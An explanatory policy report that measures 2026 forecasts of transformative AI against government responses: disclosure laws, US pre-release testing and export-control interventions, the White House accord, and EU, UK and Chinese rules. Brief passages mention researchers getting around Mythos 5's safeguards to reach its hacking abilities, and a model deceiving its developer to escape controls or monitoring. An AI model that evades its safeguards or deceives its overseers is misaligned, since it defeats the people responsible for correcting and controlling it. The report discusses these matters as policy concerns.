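# The gap between predictions of transformative AI and the scale of government policy

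## What is predicted and how a policy response can be measured against it

Several people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to match or exceed human experts within a few years, and they compare its likely effects to those of nuclear weapons or the industrial revolution. Governments have so far responded mostly with modest measures: laws that make companies publish information, voluntary agreements, and institutes that test AI models. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about whether this mismatch is a mistake.

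Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, illustrates both sides of the gap between predictions and policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI keeps improving with added computing power "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws mainly require disclosure. Developers must describe their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A company could comply with a law of that kind by publishing the required documents, even if it built and released AI as capable as Amodei predicts.

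### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work at about the level of capable humans. Forecasters make this loose definition more precise in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires every cognitive ability the human mind has. A system that did ordinary office work very well without ever having an original scientific idea might meet RAND's definition but would not meet Hassabis's.

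Transformative AI is AI of any design whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It need not be general. A system that only designed new materials could qualify if those materials changed society enough. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how the next few years might go, predicted an impact over the coming decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution".

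Superintelligence, as researchers use the word, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The US executive branch now uses the term for AI in general. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). So an American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may mean ordinary AI, such as a spam filter, and the phrase alone is no evidence that the official expects machines to surpass people.

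A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, and this makes it harder to draft laws about them.

### The predictions

The most detailed of the short forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

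These numbers were new. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November. The revision is probably partly a proper response to strong evidence and partly a sign that the model was not much good.

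Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a similar-sounding forecast much earlier, but about a lower level of capability. For many years Legg gave about even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things a typical person can do, rather than a top expert.

Hassabis expects AGI a little later and uses a stricter definition of it. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away, which Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, takes to mean roughly 2028 or 2029. He attached no probability. He has proposed a demanding check, the Einstein Test, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His forecast had shortened over the year. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*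 (2026), from the Chinese outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it was three to five years away. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so it is uncertain exactly how much the forecast shortened and when.

Amodei's "year or two", counted from June 2026, runs to the middle of 2028. He called the outcome likely but gave no probability. He also uses his own milestone, which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described as millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

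The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives much later dates. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. For this wave it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before about 2039 and three quarters before 2065.

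The 2050 median applies only to the 80 percent of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by that 80 percent gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and about 20 percent by 2039, though this is a rough calculation because the figures are medians of many people's answers. The panel also answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before most of the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. Whose forecasts deserve more trust is disputed, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

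### What the dates are dates of

Each of these forecasts uses a different milestone, so some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is not disagreement. An AI that replaces AI researchers at one company could exist for years before a commercial product outperforms strong professionals in every desk job at a tolerable price. Even the AI Futures Project uses more than one milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) focused on an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Sarma and colleagues think definitions explain only part of the spread, because people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

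A forecast given as a single year can mislead readers. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the modal forecast of Kokotajlo and colleagues, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. They added a note explaining this after many readers took 2027 as the date they expected.

Predicting when AI will have a capability is also different from predicting when it will affect society. Sarma and colleagues separate what a system can do, how widely people deploy it, and how far society changes as a result. They illustrate the difference with a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median year was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so much of the 69-year difference must come from asking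 about occupations instead of tasks. This makes the survey a weaker example of the distinction, but it shows how much wording matters. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift answers by ten to 15 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a better case, because the institute asked about effects separately. Its scale ranks electricity as a technology of the century, agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and the rise of humans one level higher. Experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact will match electricity's by 2040, 24 percent that it will match agriculture's, and 11 percent that it will reach the highest level, which adds up to a 70 percent chance of an impact at least as large as electricity's. Yet the same group's answers imply only about a one-in-five chance of AGI by then. Many of these experts evidently expect very large effects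 from AI that falls short of AGI, and a government that planned only around the AGI date would leave those effects out of its plans.

Other forecasters expect rapid effects once AI reaches a particular capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Hassabis has similarly predicted ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI research sped up. METR reported significant disagreement, with some people expecting the automation of AI research to transform the economy and others skeptical of effects on that scale.

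The date that matters for policy depends on the harm. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous from the day someone can run it, but job losses come only after employers have bought the systems and reorganized around them. Sarma and colleagues conclude that safety and security measures should follow capability, while workforce measures can follow the labor market.

### Measuring the gap

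The gap is the difference between what governments have done and what would be a proportionate response to a prediction, if one believed it. Measuring the gap requires specifying the prediction. Three measures make it easier to discuss.

A policy response can be measured by its strength, timing and resources. Strength is what a measure compels. A law that makes a developer publish its safety tests is weaker than one that lets a regulator stop a release when the tests go badly. Timing is when a measure takes effect relative to the predicted date. Amodei worried in June 2026 that policymakers' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. A rule that came into force in January 2029 would be too late for the AI Futures Project's milestone but two decades early for the panel's median. Resources are the money and staff behind a measure. An agency with the legal power to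 test every frontier model but enough engineers to test only one in four can use only a quarter of that power in practice. Sarma and colleagues urge funders to expand the capacity of evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They add that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

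Strength is the measure people argue about most, and the options form a ladder:

1. Disclosure. Developers must publish their safety procedures and report incidents, but the state cannot block a model. A law of this kind is a transparency law.
2. Mandatory testing. Someone other than the developer must examine each model for specified dangers.
3. Licensing. Nobody may release a model, or in stricter versions build one, without prior government approval.
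4. Limits on the pace of development. Rules restrict how fast developers may train or improve models, up to a temporary halt.
5. Prohibition. The law forbids a class of system outright, as the Biological Weapons Convention does with biological weapons.

Some proposals fall between rungs. Amodei's, for example, combines mandatory testing by outsiders with a government power to block a dangerous release. That is more than testing but arguably less than licensing, since a developer may release a model unless the government objects, rather than having to wait for its approval. The difference matters a good deal if the agency is slow or short of staff.

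The ladder also leaves out whether anyone can enforce a measure. A binding measure carries legal penalties or the power to stop an activity, while a voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can break without legal penalty. A voluntary commitment can sit higher on the ladder than a binding law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses new frontier models to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow. Both are voluntary limits on pace, the fourth rung, whereas the state transparency laws are binding but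 sit on the bottom rung.

It is unclear how strong a proportionate policy response would be, because the popular historical comparisons suggest different answers. The United States put fissionable material under government ownership in 1946, within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. The industrial revolution went ahead without licensing, and Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, some sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills. People who think AI resembles the bomb will want the strongest measures at once, while those who think it resembles the steam engine might accept a long period of adjustment. If Hassabis is right that AI will bring change ten times as fast, though, the equivalent of those sixty years would be six.

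### Three explanations of a gap

A gap between prediction and response can exist because the prediction is wrong. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did, then disclosure laws and testing institutes may be about the right size, and the gap appears only when company forecasts are taken at face value. A late median forecast does not by itself show that these measures are enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for contingencies they consider unlikely when the damage would be great enough, and a one-in-five chance by 2039 is not especially unlikely.

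The gap can also exist because the response is too small. Lifland and colleagues hold a strong version of this view. They think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend), and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it would be wrong if the policy they want worked.

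Modest action may be correct even if the prediction is plausible, because nobody yet knows which strong measure would help. On this view, governments should acquire information, staff and legal powers now so that they can choose stronger action later. People who expect transformative AI soon can also hold this view. Hassabis expects AGI by about 2029 but told the *Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

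## What governments had done by December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to get permission before releasing a model. But that summer the US government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch. The American response had therefore gone further than the laws and orders alone suggest.

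### The June order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). For more than a year afterwards, federal policy mostly aimed to remove obstacles for the industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces that aim from an action plan in July 2025 to legislative recommendations in March 2026.

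Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, changed this because it was alarmingly good at hacking. In May the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that an interagency task force would evaluate the most advanced models before the public could use them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal. On June 2 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Amodei's essay that month called incremental.

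The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for their developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though some accounts, such as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), describe them as a review before the later public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

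The order therefore belongs on the second rung of the ladder, testing, but the testing is voluntary and covers only one danger. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. A model that could automate AI research but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered, although the AI Futures Project expects automated research in 2027 and worries about it most. Axios also noted that CAISI had no role in the order, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to explain why.

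The industry had won a concession before the signing. In May, Trump postponed an earlier version of the order with a 90-day review period, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless warned clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order was "voluntary in form" but set up a significant system for reviewing models before release.

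### Whether the White House approves models

On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models the company had just released. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

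The letter came after another US company warned senior officials, according to press reports that Mayer Brown cites. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to the models' full hacking abilities. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. On June 30 he withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risks, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had meanwhile added safeguards, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

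On June 26, without having received a letter, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Combs (2026) reported the arrangement in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

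In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner uses these events to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. He writes that no single step creates a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one. OpenAI may have agreed to the government's request, but it had watched Anthropic lose its best products two weeks earlier. The Center is liberal and hostile to Trump, which may color Conner's speculation about how the president might abuse the power but does not change the sequence of events.

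In July a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. In the same report, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that the administration was choosing which companies and organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can pick a model's early users without formally approving its launch. For a developer that waits for officials to signal support before widening access, this differs little from formal approval.

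Less evidence is available after July, largely because the government stopped disclosing details of its work. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Members of Congress attacked an "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the large developers had read it but most open-source developers had not, which Stan (2026) considered an advantage for the large developers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* (The Information) found that companies hoping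 to become trusted partners were confused.

On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill to license advanced models would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". All three write for *Transformer*, a newsletter that follows AI policy closely, so the remark is some evidence that this approach continued into the winter. However, they made it in parentheses in an article about bills and gave no example.

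In June and July 2026 the administration in effect licensed three frontier models by deciding when the public could use them. It probably still expects developers to consult it before a major launch. The public record does not show whether it has since refused a release that a company wanted to make.

### The legal basis for blocking a model

The June 12 letter relied on export-control law. The June order cannot be the legal basis for any of this, because section 3(c) disclaims the power. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company privately that it now needs a license to export a particular thing. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach the military-intelligence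 services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds share a weakness, because they apply only to exports. American law treats some events inside the country as exports, such as an engineer in California showing controlled source code to a Chinese colleague. But the law requires a "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable and reads the answer never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau wrote that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's lawyers add three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. They also mention a pending bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that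 the bureau doesn't already have it.

The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that access to a model gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one. The analogy is good but not decisive, since distillation may be much cheaper and more effective than reverse engineering.

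The letter's breadth is another problem. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's license requirement covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they call a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

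Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may have little left to decide. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again, despite the doubts about it. It could also do so quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

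This legal uncertainty hurts a developer more than it hurts the government. A company could refuse a request, receive a letter, sue and perhaps win, but its best model would be off the market while its competitors sold theirs, so the threat can work even if the legal theory is wrong. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the bureau could formalize the practice by publishing a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the government.

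The American response is therefore stronger than its formal texts suggest. Officials reached the third rung, licensing, for models that are good at hacking, but they did so without a statute or a published standard, and a different secretary could end the practice at any time.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed two documents on AI. One, an order on the term "Super Intelligence", applies only to federal documents and communications (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so it does not belong on the ladder.

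The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more substantial. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it alongside the president. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The whole document takes up two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

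1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
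4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and listed companies handle financial risk in roughly this way, and the arrangement is sensible for a company that knows what its controls should be. The accord does not yet specify those controls. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so auditors had no common standard to apply when the accord was signed. The four layers also do not set how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back, or require a company to delay a release after a bad audit. On the ladder, the accord is a weak, voluntary form of testing, because the auditor examines the company's controls and does not have to examine the model itself.

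In early October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow this up (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

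At that first meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and what they called "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of three vice chairs, got the job of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. These warnings would be first-rung disclosure, made to officials rather than to the public.

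On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies could therefore meet every deadline before anyone had found out whether the controls work. Three months from signature to hired auditors is still fast compared with a new statute, which would usually take longer to reach its first deadline.

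The accord creates no legal duties, and a company that misses the deadlines faces no penalty under it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Clayton and the vice chairs were sterner, warning companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not name a punishment. The government could still put pressure on a company by sending another export-control letter or buying from somebody else. Tucker reported in August that technology companies were offering the White House safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. These threats may well secure cooperation from companies that want the government's business or goodwill, but only if officials care enough to use them.

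### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a quantity that only the largest training runs reach. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

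Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, and the law holds the company to it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning behind this approach. Legislators who act early may lock in useless rules, and those who wait may be too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose evidence that the state can check and learn from. The report concludes that California must still strengthen outside assessment of companies' claims and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

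California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that under both the California and New York laws this harm must come from a single incident, and that most types of reportable incident require actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. So if a model broke into a company's network, hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer, California might never receive a report.

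New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same revenue threshold for large developers. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model. All three laws belong on the first rung. They are binding, but a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue, so their force comes mainly from publicity and from the lawsuits that a broken promise might invite.

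In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states with funding cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. At the signing, Trump argued that companies should have "a central source of approval when they need approval", which they more or less had six months later.

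States can also go to court, and at least one has sought a measure much higher on the ladder. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The court has not granted the request so far, but doing so would put a binding limit on development, which is the fourth rung.

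### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the strongest binding rules written specifically for frontier models. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and summarize their training data since August 2, 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

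Enforcement began a year later, on August 2, 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the limit is $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also run its own evaluations, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. This makes the Act stricter than mandatory testing and just short of licensing, since a developer can release a model without approval but may later have to withdraw it. Models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

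Most of the European delay concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules by up to 16 months, but it did not propose changing when enforcement against general-purpose models would start. Preparation still ran late. The EU published transparency guidelines five days before the August 2 date, according to The Framework (2026), a policy podcast. The Commission negotiated with Anthropic to examine Mythos and confirmed an agreement on June 1, the day before Trump signed his order and two months before the Commission could have fined anyone for refusing.

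Britain has expertise in frontier AI but no law regulating it. The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before and after release. Developers take part voluntarily, as they do under the American framework, but the British institute publishes much of what it finds.

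China has required something close to a license since August 15, 2023. Under its interim measures for generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, that includes any popular chatbot. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content. These rules are binding and on the third rung, but they mainly address what a chatbot might tell its users. The 2023 measures don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could build an extremely capable system for its own research without meeting their requirements.

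This last gap also exists outside China. Licensing and release reviews apply when a model reaches customers, but the AI Futures Project's forecast is about AI used inside the company that built it. The EU's systemic-risk duties and SB 53 partly cover the period before release. The June letter to Anthropic briefly went further, intentionally or not, by restricting the company's own foreign employees.

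### Money and staff

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that a rule requiring an evaluation before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed agency would either delay every release or approve models with little scrutiny.

Public evaluators have tiny budgets compared with the industry's spending. The UK institute, the better funded of the two, said in 2025 that it had a budget of £66 million a year, or somewhat under $90 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors to expect capital spending of about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. The low end of those plans totals $490 billion, which is more than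 5,000 times the UK institute's annual budget and 49,000 times the $10 million for the US institute.

The ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat. Much of the companies' money goes on buildings and chips, not all of it is for AI, and regulators aren't expected to spend as much as the industries they oversee. Few models need testing, too. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks that, with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. A few hundred specialists with enough computing power might keep up with five companies. The June order turned to the NSA to test models' hacking ability. The NSA does not publish its budget, so actual American spending on these tests is probably far higher than CAISI's funding suggests. For other dangers, the public evaluators remain the main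 federal resource.

### Where each measure stands

The table lists the measures by date, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Date | Rung | Legal force | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures for generative AI | July 2023 | Licensing, for services offered to the public | Binding | August 15, 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute's model testing | November 2023 | Testing | Voluntary | Since the institute's founding |
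| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | Between testing and licensing | Binding | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Disclosure | Binding | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Disclosure | Binding | January 1, 2027 |
| US order on frontier models and cybersecurity | June 2, 2026 | Testing, for hacking ability only | Voluntary for companies | Framework complete by August 1, 2026 |
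| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | Licensing of two models | Binding, on a disputed legal basis | June 12 to June 30, 2026 |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Licensing in practice | Informal | June 26 to about July 8, 2026 |
| US order on the term "Super Intelligence" | September 29, 2026 | None | Binds federal agencies only | September 29, 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29, 2026 | Testing of company controls | Voluntary | Deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |

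## The view that the predictions are inflated and the response is about right

The case that disclosure laws and voluntary testing are roughly the right response to AI has four premises:

1. Powerful technologies change society through institutions such as firms, hospitals and courts, and institutions change slowly.
2. A high score on a test does not give an AI system power in the world.
3. Ordinary regulation can therefore keep up, provided that society also gets better at absorbing harm.
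4. Drastic intervention is expensive, and it does the most damage if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

If all four are true, governments should not license models or limit how fast companies develop them.

On this view, AI can still matter a great deal. The best-known version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They may well expect transformative AI, but they think the transformation will take decades.

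### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. During diffusion, people and firms have to decide to use the products, and workplaces, laws and habits have to adapt to them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies these stages to law. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. A company might finish the model in months while law firms take years to adopt the tool, because partners have to trust it and courts have to tolerate it.

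Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology. The old equipment has obvious drawbacks, but replacing it requires many organizations to act together. Safety risks also slow adoption. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals, which gives hospitals good reason to be slow to adopt the next tool.

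Narayanan and Kapoor cite low figures for AI use. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

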